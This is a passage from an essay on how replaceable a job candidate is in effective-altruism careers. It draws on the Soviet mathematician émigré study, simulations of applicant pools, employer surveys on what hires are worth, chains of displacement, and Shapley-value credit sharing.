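Paul, the commenter who replied to Kuhn that trading firms would raise their hiring bars as more people entered finance, thought this was how the ordinary market model looks from inside a firm. A firm hires anyone who will make it money, and how good a candidate must be to do that depends on how crowded the industry is. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepted that Jane Street and GiveWell were exceptions because they could not find enough people, but expected such cases to be rare for entry-level jobs.

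So an employer's description of its own hiring is not enough to determine p. It is more revealing to ask what the employer would do if twice as many strong candidates applied next year. If it would hire twice as many people, p is low, but if it would become more selective, p is high.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Direct measurements of displacement are rare, but the end of the Soviet Union made one possible. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, which already had about 29,000 active mathematicians. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the economists Borjas and Doran studied what happened to the Americans.

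American universities created few new posts for the arriving Soviet mathematicians. Departments that award PhDs employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 in 1994–95. In the 82 leading departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613 over the same period. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all refused.

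Borjas and Doran could separate the effect of the émigrés from other changes because the two countries had specialised in different fields of mathematics. In the late 1980s Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Nobody had chosen a field expecting the Soviet Union to collapse. Borjas and Doran therefore scored each American mathematician on how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet research, and compared the output of high and low scorers before and after 1992.

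American mathematicians whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years they lost 2.2 papers, while the average American mathematician published 6.8 in that period. Younger mathematicians suffered most. Working in a department that later hired an émigré raised the chance of moving to another institution by about ten percentage points for those who had started publishing after 1980, but made no difference for their older colleagues.

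The totals are closer to what we need for p. From 1992 to 1999 the Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than their earlier records predicted, while the émigrés published 371 a year. That is about 1.6 fewer American papers for every émigré paper. The estimate is imprecise, and the overall fall of 236 papers a year is not statistically significant, so the result is also consistent with émigré papers replacing American papers one for one.

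The figures for 1992 to 2008 are less clear. The Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than predicted and the émigrés published 433, so only about one American paper was lost for every three émigré papers. But the margin of error on the 149 is wide enough to include both no displacement and full displacement. The smaller number also doesn't show that the Americans recovered. Borjas and Doran used a different method for the long-run prediction, and when they looked at individuals, those with the most Soviet-like research did at least as badly after 2000 as in the 1990s.

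Papers are also an imperfect measure of jobs. Soviet mathematicians competed for space in journals as well as for posts, and they could publish without emigrating. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had arrived, but also where mathematicians published more in international journals. Some of the drop in American papers therefore had nothing to do with who held which post. Borjas and Doran cannot tell whether people who stopped publishing had stopped writing or could no longer get their work accepted. A department may also have hired an émigré because a young American had already failed to get a permanent post there. Borjas and Doran think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, since most of the émigrés were much more senior.

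The study is good evidence that when the number of posts barely grows, new arrivals can displace people already in the field, even in a subject where one person's ideas are supposed to help everyone else. It is weaker evidence about ordinary applicants, because the émigrés were exceptionally productive. They published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times as many as the Americans they joined.

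## How much better is the person hired than the next-best candidate?

Even if someone else would certainly fill a post, the person who takes it makes a difference by doing the work better. In MacAskill's example, Sophie saves ten lives a week and the next-best candidate is 90% as good, so she saves one more life a week than they would. If the best candidate has twice the impact of the next-best, as Todd guessed in 2020, she saves five more.

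In 2019 Rob Wiblin, a colleague of Todd's, used spreadsheets to check whether a large pool of applicants contains someone nearly as good as the best. He described the results in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* He randomly generated pools of imaginary applicants and measured the gap between the best and the second-best as the pool grew. Whether the gap shrank or grew depended on how ability was distributed.

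### Two distributions of ability

In a normal distribution, most people are close to the average, and the numbers fall away equally on both sides. The standard deviation measures the spread. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% are within two. Height is roughly normally distributed, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. Each standard deviation up the log scale then multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, so a few people end up far above everyone else, as happens with incomes and academics' citation counts. The spread depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. If sigma is 0.4, a worker one standard deviation above the median on the log scale produces 1.5 times as much as the median worker, and one two standard deviations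 above produces 2.2 times as much. If sigma is 1, the multiples are 2.7 and 7.4.

Wiblin found that with a normal distribution, the gap between the top two applicants fell quickly as the first few dozen people applied, then settled at around 0.3 standard deviations. With his log-normal distribution, the gap kept growing. A bigger pool contains more people who might nearly match the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone extraordinary, and the second effect was stronger. At a sigma of 0.4, the two effects cancelled out, so the gap stayed the same.

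The table gives an example of each case. The median applicant produces 100 units of work, and the top two applicants are as far above the median as they would be on average for the size of the pool. That is 2.51 and 2.15 standard deviations in a pool of 100 people, and 3.24 and 2.95 in a pool of 1,000.

| Distribution of output | Applicants | Best | Second-best | Gap | Second-best as a share of best |
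|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 25 | 100 | 163 | 154 | 9 | 94% |
| Normal, standard deviation 25 | 1,000 | 181 | 174 | 7 | 96% |
| Log-normal, sigma 0.4 | 100 | 273 | 236 | 37 | 87% |
| Log-normal, sigma 0.4 | 1,000 | 366 | 326 | 40 | 89% |
| Log-normal, sigma 1 | 100 | 1,230 | 860 | 370 | 70% |
| Log-normal, sigma 1 | 1,000 | 2,560 | 1,920 | 640 | 75% |

Replaceability depends on how much of the work would get done anyway, which is the share in the last column. That share rises with the number of applicants in all three cases, so the best of 1,000 applicants is slightly more replaceable than the best of 100. The employer still loses more work if the best of 1,000 declines, because the gap grows from 370 to 640 units in the last two rows. Wiblin thought the most surprising result was that the top candidate becomes less replaceable as more people apply when ability varies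 a lot, but that is true only of the gap.

The gap still matters for choosing a career, because the formula subtracts a (the good you would do in your best alternative) from an amount of work, not a percentage. Suppose your donations would do as much good as 500 units of work. If you are the best of 100 applicants in the most unequal case, you should donate, because taking the job adds only 370 units. If you are the best of 1,000, you should take the job, even though someone else would have done a larger share of it.

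However, the gap grows only because the person hired from a larger pool tends to be a better worker. Extra applicants don't make any particular person harder to replace. Someone two standard deviations above the average has an 81% chance of being the best of ten applicants, a 10% chance of being the best of 100 and practically no chance of being the best of 1,000. If they do come first in a large pool, the runner-up is probably close behind.

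We can also infer sigma from the two guesses about Sophie. With 100 applicants, MacAskill's guess that the runner-up is 90% as good implies a sigma of about 0.3. Todd's guess that the runner-up is half as good implies a sigma of about 1.9, which would mean that a worker one standard deviation above the middle produces nearly seven times as much as the median applicant. Todd's factor of two therefore describes a typical round only if applicants are very unequal. But gaps vary a lot from round to round, so a gap that large can occur occasionally even when applicants are less unequal. With a sigma of 1, the best of 100 applicants is at least twice as good as the second-best in about one round in seven.

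Wiblin was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine. That evidence favours a figure close to MacAskill's in Sophie's case. He suspected that the best people stand out more in academic research, but warned that citation counts probably exaggerate the differences between researchers.

### Hiring several people at once

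One organisation that was trying to hire ten people told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. Wiblin's model explains this difficulty, because under its log-normal distribution the gap between the tenth-best and eleventh-best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best and second-best. In the most unequal case in the table, the tenth-best of 100 applicants produces about 370 units and the eleventh-best about 350.

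How easy each of the ten people hired is to replace depends on their rank. Under slot hiring, the eleventh applicant gets the offer whichever of the ten declines. The eleventh would do 95% as much as the tenth, but only 28% as much as the first, who produces 1,230 units. The ten produce about 610 units each on average, so someone who has an offer but doesn't know their rank should expect their replacement to do a little under 60% as much. If an organisation hires faster than its pool of suitable applicants grows, its later hires also become easier to replace, because it takes the best applicants first and the gaps between those left are smaller.

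### Mistakes in choosing and who applies

All these figures assume that the employer can see exactly how good each applicant is. Wiblin also tried a version in which the employer's assessment was the applicant's true productivity multiplied by a random error, typically between 0.4 and 2.2. As he expected, the gaps got smaller. People come first in a hiring round partly because they are good and partly because they were lucky, so the real gap between first and second choice tends to be smaller than the one the employer sees.

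Imperfect assessments can greatly narrow the gap between the first and second choice. Suppose an employer's assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of applicants' real output, where 0 means the assessments are worthless and 1 means they are perfect. With a sigma of 1 and 100 applicants, the second choice would do about 84% as much as the first, compared with 70% if the assessments were perfect. The second choice would turn out to be the better worker in about 44% of hiring rounds.

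Self-selection may narrow the gap further. People who would be especially bad at a job seldom apply, and the most talented may be looking for something more senior, so applicants can be much more alike than the population they come from. Wiblin was less sure what happens when an employer looks harder for applicants. The best people may be busy elsewhere and need persuading, so a longer search would find better candidates. Or the best-suited people may apply early, and those who need persuading may have been right to hold back.

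### What employers would want in exchange for a recent hire

Employers can see real candidates, so 80,000 Hours asked them to put a price on the people they had hired. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports an early attempt, in which twelve organisations said how much they would want in donations in exchange for not having made their last hire. The median answer was $307,000.

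A larger survey followed in August 2017, covering leaders of effective altruism organisations and a few independent researchers and donors. Respondents said how much compensation they would have needed to be indifferent about a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports median answers of $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one.

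80,000 Hours changed the wording the next year. The survey in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked "how much financial compensation would you need to receive today" to be indifferent about a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The median answer rose to $450,000 for junior hires, such as research assistants and events organisers, and $3 million for senior ones, such as directors and chief executives. For senior hires, a tenth of respondents answered $380,000 or less and another tenth answered $20 million or more.

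The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add a new person to the movement. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The median answer was $2.5 million for someone able to get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only 18 people answered, and 80,000 Hours noted that they may have made different assumptions about what the funder would otherwise have done with the money.

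v1 − v2 is hard to derive from any of these prices. 80,000 Hours thinks the answers should already allow for a replacement, because an organisation would not pay much extra to keep someone if it could hire a person only marginally worse. But the question didn't mention a replacement, so some respondents may have imagined the post staying empty for three years and priced v1 instead.

### Why the prices were so high

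Many readers found the answers hard to believe. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) first showed that such values are possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. A hire who made its recommendations a few percent better could be worth millions of dollars over three years. The article then gave four possible explanations for the high figures.

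80,000 Hours thought the answers were quite likely to be wrong. Most respondents seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than all the ways the team would adapt, or what else it could do with a few million dollars. Leaders may also overrate their own staff. But they had some reason to give low answers too, since a high one might discourage donors.

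**Some people might be much better than others.** An organisation that hires only one or two people a year takes them from the top of its pool, where the gaps between successive candidates are widest. Even with a normal distribution, the two tallest people in a group of 100 differ in height by about as much as the 36th and 50th tallest.

Fixed costs make such differences matter more. In the review's example, three candidates produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net value is therefore $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate produces only 36% more than the second but adds five times as much net value. The third is not worth hiring, despite producing two thirds as much as the first.

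This means v1 and v2 have to be what each person adds minus what is lost by taking up other people's time. A runner-up who looks nearly as good on paper may add far less. It also makes p depend on v2, since an employer may leave the post empty if the runner-up's work would barely make up for the time spent managing them.

**Some organisations could raise money easily.** An organisation that already has all the money it can use will want a huge donation in exchange for a member of staff, because another million dollars hardly helps it. The figure it names reflects how little it needs money and is no evidence of how good the employee is. Someone who earns to give could donate to a different organisation that needs the money more.

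**Keeping someone saves the cost of finding a replacement.** The surveys asked about people the employer had already found, trained and come to trust. If a search takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000 (the review's illustrative figure), a proven employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally able stranger.

The fourth explanation matters most for applying the prices to replaceability. If you turn down an offer at the end of a hiring round, the runner-up is usually still available and the organisation has already done most of the search. If you leave after a year, it has to start a new search. The 2017 and 2018 prices are therefore more relevant to someone thinking of quitting than to someone deciding whether to accept an offer.

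### Why the same organisations hired so few people

If a junior employee is worth $450,000 over three years, an organisation ought to hire as many as it can. But the review estimated that the surveyed organisations together opened only 20 to 40 positions a year and accepted fewer than 10% of applications, sometimes far fewer.

The difficulty of hiring explains part of this. An organisation may value a proven employee highly and still expect little from its next search, because many new hires don't work out and the managers who would train them have other important work. Finding, choosing and training someone can take more than a year, and if the person is a poor fit, the organisation has to start over.

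Higher salaries would not necessarily help. One leader in the 2017 survey guessed that raising pay by 50% would increase hiring by about 10%. It would also raise total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need the same rise. Another knew of no way to attract more qualified people with money, because "They just don't really exist."

So an organisation can badly want excellent staff and still turn away good applicants. The high prices do not imply that it would hire an additional applicant, and anyone below the top few may still have almost no chance of a job.

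Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts gives an idea of the effort hiring can take. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the search, describes it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* as one of the organisation's top priorities for the year. Open Philanthropy announced the search in February and had five new full-time research staff from it by December, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

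The funder spent most of a year choosing five people, so it evidently believed that choosing well matters. The application process included an in-person trial, and in a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' review, Muehlhauser wrote that in most cases the funder could not tell who would be a good fit until roughly two months into it. If it took two months of working alongside candidates to judge them, an employer that relies on an interview and a short test knows much less about who is best.

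### The price of the second choice

The 2019 review proposed a better question for future surveys. It asks which the employer would choose if a genie offered either a new applicant, as far ahead of the next-best one as its last hire seemed to be, or a sum of money to spend on improving the world. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a simpler question in its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which surveyed 25 people at the forum, a meeting of leaders whose organisations support the effective altruism movement.

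The survey asked respondents to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much compensation they would need to make up for getting their second choice instead of their first, and how much they would need if nobody filled the role. The first answer is an estimate of v1 − v2, and the second of v1.

| Survey | What the employer would lose | Mean, junior post | Mean, senior post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | A recent hire, whom nobody could have hired for three more years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
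| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | A recent hire, who stops working for anyone for three years | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Any hire for the role | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | The first choice, with the second choice hired instead | $88,737 | $455,278 |

On these averages, the second choice for either a junior or a senior post would be about two thirds as valuable as the first, so the gap is about a third of the value of filling the post. But a few large answers can pull up an average. Rethink Priorities also gives median ratios of 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which suggests that a typical respondent saw a gap of only a fifth or a quarter. If Sophie's charity were like these organisations, her counterfactual impact would be between two and about three lives a week, which is more than MacAskill supposed and less than Todd's factor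 of two implies.

The new question also changes the comparison with earning to give. In 2018 the median price of a junior hire was $450,000 over three years, so a person would have had to donate $150,000 a year to match it. The average gap of $88,737 comes to about $30,000 a year if the job lasts three years, though the 2024 question didn't specify a period. Many people who could get such a job could earn enough elsewhere to donate that much. For them, working at the organisation is better than donating to it only if their lead over the runner-up is larger than average, or if the runner-up goes on to do something else useful.

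Rethink Priorities adds that the median value of a junior second choice was $95,000, roughly what it costs to employ one, so that person may often not be worth hiring. This depends on whether respondents had already subtracted the cost. Someone who thought it through would have, because an organisation saves the salary if it leaves the post empty, and a second choice worth $95,000 after costs would be well worth hiring. If respondents forgot to subtract it, some of these posts would stay empty without the first choice, and p would be below 1.

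Respondents also put a dollar value on adding someone to the movement whose lifetime impact matched a typical hire's. The averages were about $2 million for a junior hire and $7.3 million for a senior one. These figures cover a whole career rather than one post, and they don't compare two people who are already available, so they are not evidence of a large gap between candidates.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Respondents had 30 minutes to complete it, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed. Several found the questions on hiring too difficult, and answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 100 or more. Rethink Priorities sent a shorter version to other organisations, but only seven people replied. The people who run these organisations also have a reason to think the staff they choose are special, particularly if they want readers to apply.

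### Can an employer tell who is best?

*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a July 2025 EA Forum post, led to an argument about whether careful hiring is worth the effort. Its author would try professional contacts before running a full hiring round, and expected that an open advertisement would fill the inbox "by lunch". If strong applicants are that common, a brief search should find someone nearly as good as a full hiring round would.

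People who do the hiring disagreed about how much better the top candidate usually is. The main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism had worked on its hiring for more than six years and could not remember a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The recruiter guessed that the first choice might have twice the expected impact of the second. Sometimes the gap was so large that the organisation hired nobody and the work didn't happen. But for junior roles, someone who hired mostly operations staff at Rethink Priorities often ended up choosing fairly arbitrarily between several candidates who all seemed good.

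Both accounts may be accurate. The second recruiter suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism selects more heavily for agreement with its values and culture, which leaves fewer people to choose from. The jobs differ too. Many people can run an office well, so the top candidates for that job are likely to be closer in ability than those for a post that needs a rare combination of skills.

A commenter in the same discussion doubted that employers can identify the best candidate, and compared hiring to the SAT, the American university entrance test. A section of the SAT has many questions, a well-tested design and a reliability of about 0.9, which means that 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between students. Yet two equally able students can easily score 40 points apart on its scale of 200 to 800. If 100 students took a test that reliable, the second-highest scorer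 would be a better student than the highest scorer in roughly a quarter of cases. A hiring round has fewer tasks and more subjective marking, and it eliminates most applicants after one or two stages.

The same commenter thought the 2024 averages looked too high when converted into working hours. If the second choice is worth two thirds as much as the first, an employer should be equally happy with the first for about three and a half days a week or the second for five. That may be true of some research jobs, but few managers would accept it for a typical junior post. Respondents may also have been comparing people they had seen do the job well with runners-up they knew only from an application.

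Even if this objection is right, an employer should expect to lose something when its first choice declines, because an unreliable process still picks the better person more often than not. But it should expect to lose less than the difference in the two candidates' scores suggests. Employers rarely find out how much less, because they don't hire the runner-up to check. They could learn more by keeping their rankings and comparing them with how people later perform, especially in rounds where the first choice declined and the second took the job. A trial like Open Philanthropy's gives better evidence because several candidates do similar work for the same managers, but most applicants have to decide whether to accept a job without a two-month trial.

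## What does the displaced candidate do instead?

In MacAskill's example, the doctor who loses the charity job to Sophie saves nobody afterwards, so d is 0. In practice, a doctor who comes second for one charity job is likely to apply to another charity. If that charity would otherwise have hired someone else, that person has to look for work too.

### The chain of replacement

Todd worked through this problem in his 2012 master's thesis. His Simple Analysis is v1 − v2, the value of your work minus the value of your replacement's. He objected that this leaves out the Iteration Effect, in which one replacement leads to another. His Sophisticated Analysis therefore counts the change at every step in the chain.

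Suppose three charities each want one doctor. Without Sophie, Omar works at charity A, Priya works at charity B, and charity C can't find anyone. If Sophie takes the post at A, Omar gets the job at B instead of Priya, and Priya goes to C.

| Post | Lives saved a week without Sophie | Lives saved a week with Sophie | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 9 (Omar) | 10 (Sophie) | +1 |
| Charity B | 6 (Priya) | 7 (Omar) | +1 |
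| Charity C | 0 (nobody) | 4 (Priya) | +4 |
| Total | 15 | 21 | +6 |

The Simple Analysis counts Sophie's impact as one life a week because it covers only charity A, but her full impact is six. Counting by person instead of by post gives the same answer, since Sophie saves ten lives while Omar and Priya each save two fewer than before. In the formula, d is 5 because Omar saves seven lives at B, one more than Priya would have, and Priya saves four at C.

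Two thirds of Sophie's impact comes from charity C, which she may never have heard of, so her impact depends heavily on how the chain ends. If C would otherwise have hired a fourth doctor, who would have saved three lives there and now does nothing useful, Sophie's impact falls to three lives. If C has no vacancy and Priya leaves medicine, it falls to two.

Even two lives a week is more than the Simple Analysis gives. Charity B hires Omar over Priya because he is better, so B gains when he becomes available. As long as employers choose well and the jobs are worth doing, each later step increases the total impact or leaves it unchanged. But the gains begin only when people start their new jobs. While Omar is still looking for work and Priya is still at B, Sophie's impact is one life a week.

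*How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (Todd, 2017) described two ways the chain can end. Someone can join an organisation that uses bar hiring, and so displace nobody, or take the best job that is still vacant. At worst, Todd argued, your taking a job leads to someone filling that vacancy. The chain is worth less if good jobs have run out, a possibility Koehler and colleagues discussed in 2020.

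Todd had also seen the chain work in reverse, when people turned down jobs because they thought they were replaceable. The organisation then had to hire somebody from another high-impact role. If Sophie declines the post at A, for instance, charity B loses Omar and charity C loses Priya.

Todd's thesis then defends what he called the Dominance Thesis, that the consequences of a job, counted in this way, typically determine which career is ethically preferable. Even if that is right, few people could do the calculation. Sophie would need to know who came second at three charities and how good each runner-up would be in a different job. Todd's 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, which revised the argument, described these effects only as "complicated ripple effects".

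### When the displaced candidate shares your aims

A chain of displaced candidates is most valuable when everyone in it wants roughly what you want. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer taking a job at one charity. The next-best candidate then goes to a second charity, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled, and that person goes to a third, replacing someone barely qualified. The post, written by someone who works in government policy, limits the argument to jobs such as charity work and uncontroversial parts of the civil service. In party politics, the runner-up may want the opposite of what you want.

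People with rare skills can indirectly fill a vacancy elsewhere. If a machine learning expert joins a small charity that had several good applicants, one of the other applicants may take a job that would have stayed empty.

When people share aims, the best job for you also depends on who else could do it. In his 2017 talk, Todd imagined a research job and an outreach job, with two people to fill them. Charlie would produce 2 units of value in research and 1 in outreach, and Dora would produce 10 in research and 2 in outreach. Charlie produces more in research than in outreach, so he will take the research job if he considers only himself. That leaves outreach to Dora, and together they produce 4 units. If Charlie does outreach instead, they produce 11. Economists would say that Charlie has a comparative advantage in outreach, even though Dora is better at both jobs.

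80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls Charlie's mistake "single-player thinking", meaning he treats everyone else's choices as fixed. This is reasonable when other people won't react. If the person you displace is an ordinary corporate employee with no interest in doing good, you can mostly ignore what they do next. But a rejected applicant at a charity is likely to look for another way to help.

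### When the displaced candidate has other priorities

People who want to do good may disagree about which problems matter most. Suppose the three charities work on different problems, and the figures in the table are units of work instead of lives. Charity A works on the problem Sophie considers most important. She thinks a unit of work at B is worth half as much as one at A, and a unit at C a tenth as much. By her values, her impact is now 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.9 units, instead of six.

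This could change her decision. If she could do three units of work on her favoured problem in a post that nobody else would fill, she should now take that post, even though it would have been only half as good as the job at A if she had valued all three charities equally.

The discount usually grows along the chain, since each person tends to have less in common with you than the one before. It may level off if the chain stays within effective altruism. If a tenth of the movement shares Sophie's priorities, about a tenth of the work at the far end of the chain may still serve those priorities.

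Someone with unusual priorities therefore has an extra reason to earn to give or to take a job that would otherwise stay empty, because most of the benefit then goes to a cause they chose. They have less reason to compete for jobs at organisations that serve every cause, such as those that give career advice. Taken to an extreme, the argument suggests applying to the organisation whose work you value least, so that its next-best candidate does something better instead. You could hardly do this without deceiving the employer, and there are surely better uses of a career.

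Employers can also consider what the applicant they reject will do instead. Suppose one applicant would do 10 units of good at a research nonprofit and 7 elsewhere, while another would do 8 at the nonprofit and only 1 elsewhere, in an academic job on an unimportant problem. Hiring the stronger applicant produces 11 units in total (10 + 1), while hiring the weaker one produces 15 (8 + 7). The nonprofit may still prefer people who share its aims, particularly for work that managers find hard to check, since a less committed researcher could leave out a result that makes three months of their work irrelevant.

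### A shortcut from baseball

Most people can't trace the whole chain of displaced candidates, so one effective altruist suggested a shortcut from baseball, where statisticians compare a player with the substitute the team would have called up in that player's place. The equivalent for a career is to take the candidate's work and subtract that of the least able person who could get a job in the field.

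If all the jobs in a field are alike, the amount a candidate adds by joining is exactly their output minus that of the person left without a job. Suppose a field has three identical posts and four candidates, who would produce 10, 9, 7 and 4 units of work. If the best candidate goes elsewhere, the other three produce 20. If the best candidate joins, the weakest drops out and the field produces 26. The difference is 6, which is 10 − 4. Comparing the best candidate with the runner-up gives only 1.

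The inventor of the shortcut tested it against other ways of thinking about impact, using simulated careers. There were four views in all:

- The *naive view* counts all the work you would do.
- The *single-comparison view* subtracts what the next-best candidate would do.
- The *replacement view* is the baseball shortcut.
- The *God view* compares everyone's total output with and without you, and is correct by definition.

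Each run had two fields, A and B. The simulation gave each person a random level of talent and each job a random multiplier, both from log-normal distributions. The multipliers were there because some jobs let you achieve more than others. The most talented people got the best jobs, and output was talent times the multiplier. The simulation then drew one jobholder at random from each field, treated the two as a single person choosing between careers, and recorded which field was better under each view. Each scenario had 10,000 runs.

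| Scenario | Naive | Single-comparison | Replacement | God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields, each with 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| As above, but people in A are more talented | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, B has 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, B has 200 people and 100 jobs | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

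*Share of runs in which each view favoured field A.*

The single-comparison view does badly in the third scenario, where it favours the smaller field about three-quarters of the time. Neighbouring candidates are further apart in a small pool, so the best candidates look hard to replace. But that gap matters less once everyone below them moves up or down a place. The replacement view stays within about four percentage points of the God view throughout.

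This support is weaker than it seems, because the table shows how often each view favours A, not how often that choice is right. Someone tossing a coin would also favour A half the time in the first scenario, but would be wrong in about half the runs. The shortcut's inventor gave only a 15% chance that people would do noticeably more good if they adopted it.

A version based on personal fit, measured against the average as in 80,000 Hours' career guide, did worse, choosing the wrong field in at least 30% of runs in the second scenario and at least 17% in the fourth.

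The simulations also assume that anyone without a job in their field produces nothing. They allow for a chain of replacement but still assume MacAskill's third premise for the last person displaced. In practice, it isn't obvious where a field ends. An animal welfare researcher could look for the least able person in animal welfare research, or in any research that aims to do good, and get very different answers.

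### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano (2013), later a well-known AI safety researcher, considered how displacement spreads through the economy. If you take a job, the candidate you displace takes another and displaces someone else, and each move shifts wages slightly. Nobody can track all these people, so Christiano compared the labour market before and after you joined it. If the market uses workers efficiently, your extra labour ends up wherever employers or donors most reward another worker with your skills. On this simple model, it makes no difference which job you take.

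The choice matters because people also differ in what they want from a job. When you accept lower pay for work that does more good, you make the workforce slightly more willing to do such work, so slightly more of it gets done. A donation slightly changes what people are willing to pay for. Christiano therefore thought that choosing between a charity job and earning to give means comparing these two effects.

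In Sophie's case, taking the charity job adds one doctor willing to work for $50,000, which makes hiring slightly cheaper for charities. If she donates instead, charities have $100,000 more to spend on salaries. Both choices bring doctors into charity work through the same market, which is another reason to discount the work of the doctors her donations pay for, as well as her own.

Christiano was unsure whether the later steps of this argument were reasonable, and hoped that people who knew more economics would take it up. The argument fails if your values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the jobs you take. It also includes no numbers, and depends on wage adjustments that may not happen at a few small nonprofits. Still, in the comments on Kuhn's post, Todd called it the best attempt he knew of to model replaceability. The Paul who commented there on bar hiring was apparently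 Christiano, since he mentions having written a post on replaceability.

### Dividing the credit

If everyone claims their full counterfactual impact, the claims may not add up to what the group achieved. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each, and a project that costs $2,000 and would produce 15 units of good. If both donate their money to it, each can truthfully say that the 15 units would not exist without their donation, so together they claim 30 units, twice what the project produced.

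This can affect what Alice and Bob do. Each could have funded a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, for a total of 20. But if Alice expects Bob to give to the joint project, her money adds 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere, so she joins him, and Bob reasons the same way about her. Sempere blames counterfactual reasoning, which is only partly fair, because the same reasoning would lead Alice to fund a separate project if she expected Bob to do so. Their difficulty is that neither knows what the other will do. 80,000 Hours recommends treating people whose decisions are linked like this as a single agent, which here means comparing 15 units from the joint project with 20 from two separate ones.

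Claims can also add up to less than the total number of lives saved. With all three doctors at work, the charities in the earlier table save 21 lives a week. They would save six fewer without Sophie, five fewer without Omar if Priya took his place at B, and four fewer without Priya. Those claims add up to 15, so nobody gets credit for the other six lives saved each week.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit so that the shares always add up to exactly the total. You imagine people joining a project one at a time, credit each person with what they add on arrival, and average each person's credit over every possible order. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, use the example of two farmers who must both lift a lump of hardened magma to move it. Whoever arrives second adds everything, and each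 farmer is second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. By the same method, Alice and Bob get 7.5 units each for the joint project.

Sempere also applies the method to hiring. Suppose an organisation has a post worth 100 units and two equally good applicants, Ana and Ben, who would otherwise be idle. The work needs the organisation and one applicant. These three can arrive in six orders:

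- In four of them, the organisation arrives after at least one applicant and adds all 100 units.
- In one, the organisation comes first and Ana second, so Ana adds the 100.
- In one, the organisation comes first and Ben second, so Ben adds the 100.

The organisation's Shapley value is therefore about 66.7, and Ana and Ben get 16.7 each. Either applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other would have done the job. With only one applicant, the credit splits 50–50, though each side could claim a counterfactual impact of 100. With three, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant 8.3. Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4 for seven applicants, but those are the values for six. For seven, they are 87.5 and 1.8.

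Sempere wants people to choose actions by their Shapley value, but this can reduce the total good done. Suppose Ana and Ben would each do 100 units of good in the same job, and Ana could do 10 units elsewhere. Ana's Shapley value for taking the job is 16.7, so she takes it, Ben stays idle, and the total is 100. If she had gone elsewhere, Ben would have done the job and the total would have been 110.

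Defenders of the method reply that Ana has applied it carelessly. The calculation should include only people who are still deciding, so if Ben and the organisation have already made up their minds, she should treat their choices as fixed. That leaves only Ana, so taking the job adds nothing and going elsewhere adds 10. This gives her the right answer, but the Shapley value for one person is just counterfactual impact. Shapley values may therefore be a fair way to share out praise or prize money, but a person with a job offer still needs to ask what would happen if they turned it down.

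Côté and Steuwer accept that the method could in principle measure the impact of aid accurately, but think it needs far more data than anyone has. For a group of ten people, you would have to estimate what each of about a thousand possible combinations of members could achieve.

### Where rejected finalists go

Hardly anyone has collected data on what displaced candidates do. *The career and the community* (2019) reports that messages about a talent shortage misled a number of talented people, particularly recent graduates without much work experience, who couldn't find jobs in effective altruism and became disillusioned with the movement. If they gave up on doing good through their careers, d is close to zero for them. But the paper gives no figures for this, and it covers unsuccessful applicants in general, most of whom have much worse prospects than a finalist who came second.

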